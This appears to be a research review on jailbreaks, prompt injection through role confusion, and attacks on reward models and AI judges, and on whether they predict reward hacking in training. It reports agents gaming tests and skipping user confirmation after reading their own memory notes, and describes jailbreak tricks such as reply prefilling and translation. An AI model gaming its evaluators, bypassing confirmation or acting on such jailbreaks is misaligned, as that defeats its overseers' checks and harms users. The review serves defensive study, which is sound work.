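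Other attacks exploit how a model decides who is speaking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models judge this largely by the style of the text, even when its label names a different source. When an outsider's text imitated the style of a model's own reasoning, the model often treated it as its own and acted on it. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones, but rephrasing the arguments in another style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

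A single success rate for "jailbreaks" can hide these differences. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) studied 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods and found that different methods exploit different prompt features.

Pfau expected improvements in models to affect the two types of attack differently. Adding ordinary training data should steadily close gaps in generalization, but its effect on cognition attacks is less clear. Rewording or filtering inputs should help with many cognition attacks but do little about the gaps.

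Results from Ehghaghi and colleagues partly support this. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training on attacks in natural language. The extra training cut the rewriting attack's success rate from 98% to 75%, but the template attack's only from 86% to 83%. It raised the success rate of GCG, which produces unreadable attacks, from 36% to 67%.

Making the model larger had a different effect. From the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to the one with 7 billion, the computation needed for a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for the templates. Size seems to have protected the model better against strange strings than against gaps in its training, which you wouldn't expect from Pfau's argument. But the comparison is rough, because Pfau was writing about data, not size, and a few of the templates use base-64.

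An agent that reads web pages, emails and code will regularly see unusual requests, fictional scenarios and text that sounds like an instruction, but it will almost never see a particular gibberish suffix unless somebody put it there. So attacks that exploit generalization or trust are better evidence of how an agent behaves in its normal work than attacks that rely on such a suffix.

### Accurate on natural inputs, wrong under search

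Strange strings still matter if something searches for them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) reviews research on images that fool classifiers. Developers train a classifier by calculating how to adjust the network so that it makes fewer mistakes. An attacker can use the same calculation to adjust an image so that the network misclassifies it.

One explanation is that the network has learned patterns that help to identify objects but that people can't see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose work Davis describes, trained a classifier only on wrongly labelled images that had been altered to fool another classifier. It still did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained such patterns.

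Another explanation is that being right nearly everywhere is much easier than being right everywhere. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two nested spheres in a space with many dimensions. It made no mistakes on 10 million random points. But its boundary between the spheres was in the wrong place in most directions, so it still misclassified some points, and a search could find them.

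An evaluator can have the same problem, so Davis warns against using one to guide an enormous search, even if the evaluator is right about almost all natural inputs. Testing it on a random sample, however large, won't rule the problem out.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in 2018 about whether developers can fix this. Yudkowsky expected networks to keep "squiggles", odd errors that a powerful intelligence could find, and thought that no realistic amount of extra computation would remove them. Christiano guessed that training on adversarial examples would work if the network was large enough and had enough data.

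By 2024 Davis leaned slightly towards Christiano, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues. They trained classifiers to resist small alterations to images, then looked for larger alterations that still fooled the classifiers. These also changed what people saw in a glimpse, even though they moved the image less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. The classifiers had apparently learned to rely on much the same features as people.

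A commenter on the essay doubted that this would help with powerful AI. To train a network against attacks, developers have to specify which changes an attacker can make and know the right answer for each altered input. Both are possible for small changes to photographs but hard for every plan an AI might think of, and the people who supply the answers can be fooled too.

### The gibberish attack on reward models

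In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked reward models using a search that wasn't confined to natural text. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that wrote replies in ordinary language, and a fixed rule then replaced the tokens in each reply with others. The reward model scored the scrambled text, and training made the attacking model more likely to write replies that scored well once scrambled.

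They tried two rules. One shuffled the vocabulary at random and kept the same shuffle throughout. The other, called identity mapping, took the numbers one model uses to represent tokens and looked them up in another model's vocabulary, where they generally stand for different tokens.

The attacking model trained on 10,000 prompts from real users and wrote eight replies to each, so one pass through the prompts gave it 80,000 scores. These scores were its only information about the reward model. Zhang and colleagues removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their main target was a reward model built on Llama that had come first on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models judge replies. They also attacked a similar reward model built on Qwen. The results below come from 100 separate prompts, with eight replies each.

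| Text | Llama: mean score | Llama: beat GPT-5's answer | Qwen: mean score | Qwen: beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Attack with identity mapping | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack with random shuffle | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack produced repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. The Llama reward model scored this text 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

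The low scores for random tokens show that the reward model doesn't give high scores to all nonsense. Shuffling alone didn't work either. Before training, the shuffled replies averaged −18.15, and only about 1% beat GPT-5's answer. The attacking model had to learn which nonsense to write, and some of what it learned depended on length. With identity mapping, the first 1,792 tokens of the replies averaged only about 7, but the full 2,048 tokens averaged over 30, so a developer who checked shortened replies would have missed the problem.

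Reward hacking in chat models usually produces readable text, such as answers that are too long or too flattering. Earlier attacks that used reinforcement learning on reward models also kept to readable text. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search beyond readable text and found a different class of failure, which a person would spot immediately. This fits the classical argument that a flaw can be harmless until the search gets wider, which Arbital's *Context disaster* calls "More possibilities, more problems".

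The experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the scrambling. Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with GPT-5's answers and with random tokens, but did not rerun it without the scrambling. The missing drift penalty may have mattered too. Nothing scrambles a chat model's replies during training, so the model would have to write the gibberish itself, and Kwa and colleagues calculated that an ordinary chat model would almost never produce the high-scoring string they found. The gibberish attack is therefore strong evidence that these reward models have enormous errors, but it gives little reason to think ordinary training would find them.

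### Inputs that a system could reach by itself

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that networks with the design of GPT models can, with almost any parameter values, produce any output, including harmful ones, if they get the right input. Safety training can't change this. But the proof allows any series of vectors as input, while a person typing a prompt can supply only the vectors that stand for tokens. It also doesn't show how to find the right input, or that anyone could find it in a reasonable time.

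An attack result is more informative if the input is reachable, meaning that the system has a realistic chance of encountering or producing it in normal work. In *Eliciting bad contexts* (2025), Irving, Bloom and Korbak wanted a method that starts from a situation in which an agent behaves well and finds a related one in which it would deliberately behave badly. But such a method might only find jailbreaks, strings that break the model. They thought there was a sensible notion of a bad context that isn't a jailbreak, but found it hard to define. One suggestion in the discussion was to ask whether the AI would be likely to get into that situation of its own accord, without anyone choosing its inputs to cause trouble.

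To judge whether a search will find a particular text, it is better to estimate how often the system meets or writes anything with the same effect than to estimate the probability of that exact string, since any particular page of text is extremely improbable. If a model shows some behaviour once in ten million replies, 80,000 attempts have less than a 1% chance of producing it, so training would probably never reward it. But a search can still reach such a behaviour in stages if partial versions score slightly better than average. The gibberish attack improved this way, starting from replies that mostly scored very badly.

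Users can clearly reach some harmful inputs without searching for a special prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how closely three open models kept to their usual character during conversations. Coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models in character. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, pulled them away from it, and one model ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When Lu and colleagues kept the relevant internal activity within its normal range, the models gave fewer harmful replies in these conversations and also resisted jailbreaks that asked them to play another character. The same defence worked with and without an attacker, which suggests that the jailbreaks and these conversations expose the same weakness in the policy.

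### When an agent writes its own inputs

An agent constantly reads its own earlier work, including its reasoning, its files and the notes it saved last week, whereas a chat model that answers one question never reads its reply as a new prompt. Whatever the agent writes can change what it does next, so its own behaviour explores some of the same inputs that an attacker searches. Some models have reasoned their way out of a refusal with no attacker present. Saved notes may be especially persuasive because they naturally have the style that Ye and colleagues found models trust, although the study didn't test notes.

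In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested notes that agents had written during harmless work. In one experiment, a user asked an agent to do a small coding chore, such as deleting an outdated file, and told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent saved a note about this. The researchers then gave the note to the same model in a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, where it should have asked the user or run a check before acting. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped that step less than 1% of the time. With a note, Sonnet skipped it 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

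Much of the trouble began when the agents wrote the notes and turned an instruction about one chore into a standing rule. A model that rated 599 notes judged 93% of them broader than what the user had said. Suppose that acting without asking is right in one situation, c₀, and harmful in all others. An agent that follows a note exactly does no harm if the note mentions c₀. If the note omits c₀, the agent does harm with probability P(x ≠ c₀), where x is its next situation. But better notes wouldn't solve everything, because full transcripts of the original sessions still raised the two models' rates to between 10% and 60%.

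Notes can also lead an agent to exploit its evaluator. Liang and colleagues had agents repair outdated software tests, and the agents often noted that they should update the test when it disagrees with the code. The agents then got programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, because the tests contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 29% of these tasks without its notes from the repairs and on 74% with them. Claude Fable 5's rate hardly changed. The repairs had not rewarded cheating, and nobody had written the notes to cause it.

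An attacker can aim for the same result. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a paper on memory in personal AI agents, describes how an agent may apply a true memory where it doesn't belong. An attacker may exploit the same weakness by using ordinary conversation to plant a harmless-looking memory that the agent will misapply later. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how an agent can rewrite outside text as its own lasting notes and later retrieve them as apparently helpful context. By then, the agent may have no record of where the idea came from.

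Of the attacks compared here, planted memories are among the most informative about how an agent would behave without an attacker, because the agent could write nearly the same text itself. Developers can test this by replacing the planted memory with notes the agent wrote during ordinary tasks, then checking how often the failure still occurs.

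## Running both searches against the same evaluator

The most direct way to test transfer is to run both searches against one fixed evaluator. Researchers attack it from outside, train a policy on its scores, and compare the failures. If the two searches mostly succeed and fail together, attack results are a good guide to what training will do. But even when both succeed, they may have found different flaws.

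### An attack and a training run on process reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran both searches against process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Developers use them to train models to reason about mathematics. One of these evaluators, Skywork, comes in two sizes and estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the researchers used its score for the last step as the score of the whole solution. The other, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, looks for the first mistake, so they used its lowest step score.

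Tiwari and colleagues started from flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics contest for school students. They used gradients to find one string of tokens that would raise the evaluator's scores for eight of these solutions, then added it to eight solutions to problems from the 2025 contest. They put the string at the end for Skywork, but between the question and the solution for Qwen, because text after the first mistake would have had no effect there.

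| Evaluator | Mean score on 2025 problems, no string | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The strings that fooled the small Skywork model consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore". The eight scores, which can range from 0 to 1, averaged 0.924, so each must be at least 0.39 and the result doesn't depend on one or two lucky cases. The small drop for Qwen is less certain, because a single solution whose score fell by 0.34 would account for all of it. But the attack clearly failed on Qwen, since even on the eight solutions that the search had optimized, the average score was lower with 100 tokens (0.437) than with none (0.658).

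Tiwari and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 problems, using the evaluator's score as its only reward. With the small Skywork model as the evaluator, the score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. With the Qwen evaluator, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had stopped solving problems and answered all of them with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

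The attack's results therefore correctly suggested that training would exploit one evaluator, but wrongly suggested that it would not exploit the other. Tiwari and colleagues did not train a policy against the larger Skywork model, which partly resisted the attack, so we don't know whether it would also have partly resisted exploitation during training.

### Why training succeeded where the attack failed

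The attacker had to add text to a flawed solution, whereas the policy could leave the flawed solution out. In a made-up example, Qwen scores the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The solution gets the lowest of these scores, 0.1, even if the attacker adds a step that scores 0.99. The attack can work only if the added text raises the score of the flawed step. But a policy can write only the step that scores 0.99 and get 0.99. Skywork uses the score of the last step, so adding that step to the end of the flawed solution would have raised its score to 0.99.

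Tiwari and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation, that raising one step's score lowers the scores of other steps. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. An attacker who could replace the whole reply would have been a fairer comparison with the policy, and might have found the empty sentence quickly.

Both searches succeeded on the small Skywork model, but they may have exploited different flaws. To find out what training had exploited, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve the 2025 problems, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the policy's average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording cut it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it can't have come mainly from correct reasoning, because accuracy was so low. Tiwari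 and colleagues describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed.

The attack strings were also mostly stylistic, so both searches may have exploited the evaluator's tendency to give higher scores to text that sounds mathematical. Nobody tested this, for example by retraining the evaluator to ignore the attack strings and then rescoring the policy's solutions.

Checking only how the score responds to reworded ordinary solutions would have missed the problem. When Tiwari and colleagues ran this check, the score changed by only −0.02 on average for Skywork and −0.01 for Qwen. They did not select the rewordings for their effect on the score, whereas training selects the wordings that raise it. The comparison is loose, however, because the rewording check used the larger Skywork model and the training run used the smaller one.

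The experiment was small, with eight problems in each attack set, one policy and two training runs. The problems may also have been too hard for the policy to learn to solve. Tiwari and colleagues did not report a run that rewarded correct answers, which would have shown how much the policy could improve.

### Phrases that training found first

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported an almost identical sentence, in a training run that collapsed. The policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were just openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The evaluator, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, kept accepting them, even though it was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched.

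In this case reward hacking came first, and the researchers turned it into an attack. They sent ten replies that contained no answer to many other evaluators, using problems from five datasets. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were words or phrases that might open an answer, including "Solution" in three languages other than English.

| Evaluator | Empty replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one dataset |
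|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models are now old, but the results show that a failure found by training on one evaluator can affect evaluators from other developers. Larger models weren't reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had the best combination of accuracy and resistance. Asking the evaluator to reason before deciding didn't reliably help either. On school mathematics problems, reasoning and taking a majority vote raised the 7-billion-parameter model's error rate from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question from the evaluator's prompt cut the larger model's error rate on the same problems from 87.6% to zero, but on open-ended reasoning questions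 the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

The same sentence probably appeared in two separate training runs because language models often begin solutions with it. The policy only had to stop after its usual first sentence, which training could reinforce more easily than a strange string it would first have to discover. An outsider could find the same weakness by trying a few short replies, so a successful attack of this kind is a strong warning that training may exploit the weakness too.

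Zhao and colleagues repaired the evaluator by adding 20,000 bad examples to an existing set of 160,000 judged answers. For each example, they had GPT-4o mini answer a question, kept only the first sentence and labelled it as wrong. None of these sentences matched the ten test replies. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the combined set accepted empty replies only 0.1% of the time on average, and 2.9% at worst. A similar model trained on just the original 160,000 answers already averaged 1.1%, with a worst case of 11.5%, so the new examples account for less than half of the improvement. The repair did not visibly harm ordinary judging. But these rates cover only a fixed list of ten replies, and a policy training on the repaired evaluator could try any others.

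### Evaluators that fail one test and pass the other

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the reverse of Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen result. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with a two-part evaluator. A program compared the policy's answer with the correct one, and a language model rechecked any answer the program rejected. Periodically, they had GPT-4o judge 1,000 problems independently to check whether the reward was still accurate.

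One of the language models was a small DeepSeek model that Huang and colleagues had trained further to check answers. This made it more accurate on ordinary answers, but after about 450 rounds of the policy's training, the reward rose sharply while the scores GPT-4o gave its answers fell. The policy was submitting single symbols, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. Huang and colleagues turned these and other tricks into 13 types of attack and tested them on many evaluators. The table combines their results with those of Tiwari and colleagues. For Huang and colleagues' attacks, it gives the highest success rate among six representative types.

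| Evaluator | Attack from outside | Training a policy on it | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Worked | Reward hacking | Tiwari and colleagues |
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion, with extra training | Worked, up to 35.0% | Reward hacking after about 450 rounds | Huang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion, original | Worked, up to 25.5% | None seen | Huang and colleagues |
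| Qwen, 7 billion | Failed | Reward hacking within 100 steps | Tiwari and colleagues |
| xVerify, 3 billion | Almost always failed, up to 1.1% | None seen | Huang and colleagues |

All four combinations of success and failure occur, so neither test can replace the other. The table has far too few rows to estimate how often the tests agree, especially because the attacks were so different. xVerify, which resisted both, gives a verdict without writing its reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that this leaves an attacker less text to steer.

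The attack rates for the two DeepSeek models don't explain why only one suffered reward hacking. Gibberish, one of the two tricks the policy had found, fooled the original 20.8% of the time and the version with extra training 10.6% of the time, yet the reward hacking happened with the version that had extra training.

Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't capable enough to exploit the original model. Another possible explanation is that the tricks earned less reward than solving problems honestly. A trick that works on 24% of problems doesn't help a policy that can honestly solve half of them, unless the policy can save the trick for problems it would otherwise get wrong. A type of attack with a low average success rate can also include a single string that works nearly every time, and a policy needs only one such string during training. The success rate of the best single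 reply may therefore predict reward hacking better than the average for a whole type of attack.

### How much more a deliberate attack finds

The attacks and training runs in these comparisons differed in many ways. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) kept more things the same. Its attacker and ordinary policy started as the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and both were trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. The ordinary policy was rewarded only for a high score from that model. The attacker was also rewarded for a low score from a second reward model, trained on the same data in a different order. Disagreement between the two reward models suggested that the high score was a mistake.

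Bukharin and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. They counted a reply as a success when the target reward model scored it above an ordinary reply and the larger model scored it below. The attacker succeeded on 99% of 128 prompts. The ordinary policy succeeded on only 8%, even though they trained it three times as long as was useful. Its replies were often still good, despite quirks such as too much formatting.

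They repeated the comparison on three leading reward models with human judges, and the attacker won again, by 100% to 20%, 83% to 24% and 79% to 18%. One reward model gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, another failed to penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated replies without punctuation. Attacks on one reward model had little or no effect on the others, unlike the short phrases that Zhao and colleagues tested.

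A success rate from a deliberate attack can therefore greatly overstate how badly a policy will behave after ordinary training on the same reward model. The attacker used a second reward model to guide it towards mistakes. Ordinary training has no such guide, and it also reinforces better replies if they score well. The gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, so the algorithm alone doesn't determine what a search finds.

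### Does training on attacks reduce reward hacking?

Bukharin and colleagues found that making the reward model resist attacks also helps ordinary training, which was uncertain because the two searches might find mostly different failures. They added about 1,000 attack replies to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

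They then trained ordinary policies on the repaired reward model. These policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a normal reward model. Their peak quality improved only slightly, so the repair mainly delayed their decline. The whole process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse.

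A delay of this size would barely hinder a determined attacker, who can keep trying. It is more useful in training, because the developer decides when to stop. Part of the benefit may come from showing the reward model unusual bad replies of any kind. Using replies to unrelated prompts as bad examples also worked well in the same experiments, although training was less stable than with the attacks.

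Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured specific kinds of reward hacking. They trained one model, the attacker, to score well with a reward model without drifting far from normal text, and a second, the auditor, to detect the attacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activity. They then compared retraining the reward model on the attacker's replies with leaving it unchanged and reducing the reward whenever the auditor flagged a likely exploit. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy.

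| Training | Gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees | Mean reply length, in tokens | Games the tests in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained by Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the new attacks | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
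| Original reward model with the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Retraining on the new attacks removed 73% of the increase in deference to users, 79% of the increase in length and 46% of the increase in test gaming. The policy still gamed the tests about eight times as often as before reinforcement learning. The new attacks did better than Bukharin and colleagues' method on all three measures, perhaps because they stayed closer to text that a policy would write anyway.

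Beigi and colleagues call retraining a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. This is a reasonable concern, but they froze the auditor before training the policy, so a policy trained for long enough might get around the auditor too.

Training on one kind of reward hacking also affected other kinds. When the attacker trained only on coding tasks, the rate at which it gave in to users rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing had rewarded it for giving in. An auditor trained only on reply length cut the rate of giving in to users from 72.4% to 42.1% in ordinary training.

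*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports a smaller benefit from training reward models to resist several attacks at once, including spelling changes, token swaps and inserted sentences. Against swaps that used plausible replacement words suggested by a language model, the attacker's success rate fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, although the attacker needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. Training on swaps also gave little reliable protection against inserted sentences.

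Policies trained on the more resistant reward models drifted less from the starting model. An AI judge preferred their replies 46.5% of the time and the ordinary policy's replies 42.5% of the time, with the rest tied. With a stronger drift penalty, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. A reward model can therefore become slightly better for training even if a persistent attacker can still beat it easily. The number of edits an attack needs shows this improvement better than whether the attack eventually works.

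In these experiments, training on attacks reduced later reward hacking by a useful amount but never eliminated it. This fits the idea that jailbreaks and reward hacking partly share a cause.

### How to run a shared-evaluator test

A developer with an attack on an evaluator can find out whether it matters for training as follows.

1. Choose tasks with a true result that doesn't depend on the evaluator, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Freeze the evaluator, and decide in advance how large a gap between its score and the true result will count as reward hacking.
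2. Score some ordinary replies, some random text as a control, and some very short replies, which may expose a weakness without any search.
3. Attack the evaluator in several ways, and record how much computation each attack needs and whether its text is readable. Let at least one attack replace the whole reply, because a policy can do that.
4. Train several copies of a policy on the evaluator's score and several others on the true result. Save each copy at regular intervals.
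5. Give all the saved copies new problems, and compare the evaluator's scores with the true results.
6. Retrain the evaluator on the failures that the attack found, then rescore the failures that training found. Do the same in the other direction.
7. Train new policies on the repaired evaluators for longer than the first policies took to go wrong.

The sixth step shows whether the two searches used the same flaw. Suppose ordinary wrong answers score 0.2 and the policy's hacked answers score 0.8. If retraining on the attack cuts the hacked answers to 0.3 and leaves the ordinary ones at 0.2, five-sixths of the inflation is gone and the flaws overlap heavily. If the hacked answers still score 0.75, the attack found a different flaw. The developer should also retrain a copy of the evaluator on the same number of unrelated bad answers, because that alone might lower the scores. The seventh step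 is still necessary because rescoring covers only the tricks that the first policies found.

Measurements taken before training need less compute than the training runs, but they can't yet replace them. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies on school mathematics problems in 12 pairings of policy and evaluator. Policies tended to do less reward hacking when the evaluator was better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. Wang also tried to predict the results for three new evaluators from measurements taken before training, but the test was inconclusive.

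### Ways the test can mislead

A stronger AI evaluator is a risky substitute for the true result, because a policy may learn to fool both the stronger evaluator and the one it was trained on. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small evaluators to imitate a much larger one, which also served as their independent check. Policies trained on the small evaluators that reasoned before giving a score got excellent scores from the larger one, but they did so by learning a type of reply that fooled it. These replies also fooled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. One 8-billion-parameter policy used them to beat Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing about 90% of the time.

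Attack results have the same weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that AI evaluators did little better than chance at judging the output of attacks on language models. As optimization continued, people did not rate the output as any more harmful. The paper suggests that the attacks may have been exploiting noise in the evaluators.

Accuracy can stay flat because the evaluator is faulty or because the policy can't learn the task. Wang found that evaluators accepted more and more answers while no pairing's accuracy on new problems rose by more than 4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers instead of accepted ones raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the evaluator had limited that policy's improvement. The half-billion-parameter policy gained only 2.2 points, which could have been chance.

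Rising accuracy can also mislead, because training may only make a policy sample its most likely answer more often. In one of Wang's pairings, accuracy rose by 23 points when the policy sampled its answers at random, but by only 3.5 points, which could be chance, when it always gave its most likely answer. Developers should therefore measure accuracy both ways.

The program that checks final answers can also be wrong. Wang examined 300 answers that the program had marked wrong but an evaluator had accepted, and found that the program had misread 17. Twelve of these came from a single pairing, where they made reward hacking look worse than it was.

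How researchers choose attacks can determine the result. Zhao et al. and Huang et al. both took their first attacks from failed training runs, so those attacks unsurprisingly resembled reward hacking. To test whether attacks predict how a policy will behave in training, researchers need to choose the attacks before they see that behavior.

A search that finds nothing may have stopped too early. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits with 256 candidates in each, and found that smaller limits made reward models look more robust than they were. Training runs have the same problem. If Huang and colleagues had stopped training after 400 rounds, they would have reported no reward hacking on the evaluator that later collapsed.

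## Judging what a jailbreak shows about the rules a model learned

Developers can't run a shared-evaluator test on an ordinary jailbreak, because the jailbreak exposes a flaw in the policy and need not involve the evaluator. Some people think jailbreaks still bear on AI risk, even if only outsiders ever search for them, because jailbreaks reveal what training actually taught the model. Jérémy Andréoletti made this case in *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, using only plainly harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe.

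1. The rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm is simple and common in the text that models learn from. Developers have trained models to follow it for years and have strong commercial reasons to succeed.
2. The training signal was right, since nobody rewarded a model for explaining how to make sarin.
3. The model can tell that the request is bad, and apparently still can while jailbroken.
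4. Cheap changes to the request get an answer anyway. Users have put requests in the past tense, translated them into Zulu or hidden them in a JSON file.
5. The model must therefore have learned a narrow stand-in for the rule, which produces refusals on prompts like those in training and fails on others.

Andréoletti was arguing against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will pick up human values fairly easily because human writing is full of them. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* defends this view, partly by pointing to Claude 3 Opus, a model it describes as resisting attempts to make it harmful. Andréoletti replied that if the view were true anywhere, it should be true of such a simple rule. He accepted that if developers solved jailbreaks after many years of trial and error, that would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy.

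### Training that changes the first few words

The second premise needs qualifying, because a training signal can be correct on every example and still not determine which rule the model learns. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the simple rule of beginning the reply with a refusal fits the examples almost as well as the intended rule.

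Researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 and Gemma, open models from Meta and Google. The version of Llama 2 with safety training began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without it gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but that fell to 2.1% when the researchers forced each reply to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma without safety training. Text that opens with a refusal rarely complies later, and a model learns this pattern before it has any safety training.

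Safety training seems to have used this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models token by token along harmful answers, and found that their predictions differed mostly at the first few tokens. This matters because of how the probability of an answer breaks down:

chance of a harmful answer = chance of its first token × chance of the rest, given that token

Suppose, with invented figures, that training cuts the first factor from 0.7 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The rate of harmful answers falls from 63% to 0.09%, but anyone who can make the reply start with the first token of a harmful answer will get the rest 90% of the time. Some interfaces let users write the start of the model's reply, and GCG usually searches for suffixes that make the model begin with something like "Sure, here is".

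Ordinary training rarely exposes the problem. People who write example replies don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it is almost never scored on what it would do after a harmful opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that a model usually finishes a refusal once it has begun one, so training has very little to correct in the later tokens.

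Qi and colleagues describe the shortcut as a kind of reward hacking, but it differs from the case of the robot arm that fooled a camera. The evaluator scored the refusals correctly, and the developer wanted refusals to those prompts. But the prompts and replies in training fit both the intended rule and the shortcut, which makes this a case of inner misalignment.

To teach Llama 2 a deeper rule, researchers trained it further on 256 examples of replies that begin to give harmful help and then switch to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep it useful.

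| Attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes first 5 tokens of a harmful reply | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker writes first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG, same 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The improvement supports Andréoletti's claim that the model had learned a stand-in. But a few hundred examples were enough to replace that stand-in with a much better one, which is more encouraging than the post suggests. GCG still worked on almost one request in five, so shallow refusals can't be the model's only weakness.

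Llama 2 is also an old model, and newer methods produce changes that extend further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of training, which made the model suppress harmful text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a large change throughout the answer.

A model's refusals can depend on other shortcuts too. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that training favours simple cues that happen to accompany refusals, such as chat formatting, over the harder question of whether the user intends harm. A model that relied on such cues might well fail when someone put the same request in an unusual format.

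### Whether a jailbroken model recognises the harm

Andréoletti rejected the objection that a jailbreak is merely a lack of robustness, because models seem to have learned the rule and break it anyway. Research on the internal activity of models gives this argument some support. *HARC* (2026) identified one pattern of activity that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse. In Llama 3.1, the two patterns differ most in the late layers, so an input could suppress the refusal pattern and leave the harmfulness pattern in place. *HARC* proposes that some jailbreaks do this.

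*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's reply into the middle of harmful answers. The model's internal activity at those markers distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers got longer, even though the model would normally have continued the harmful answers.

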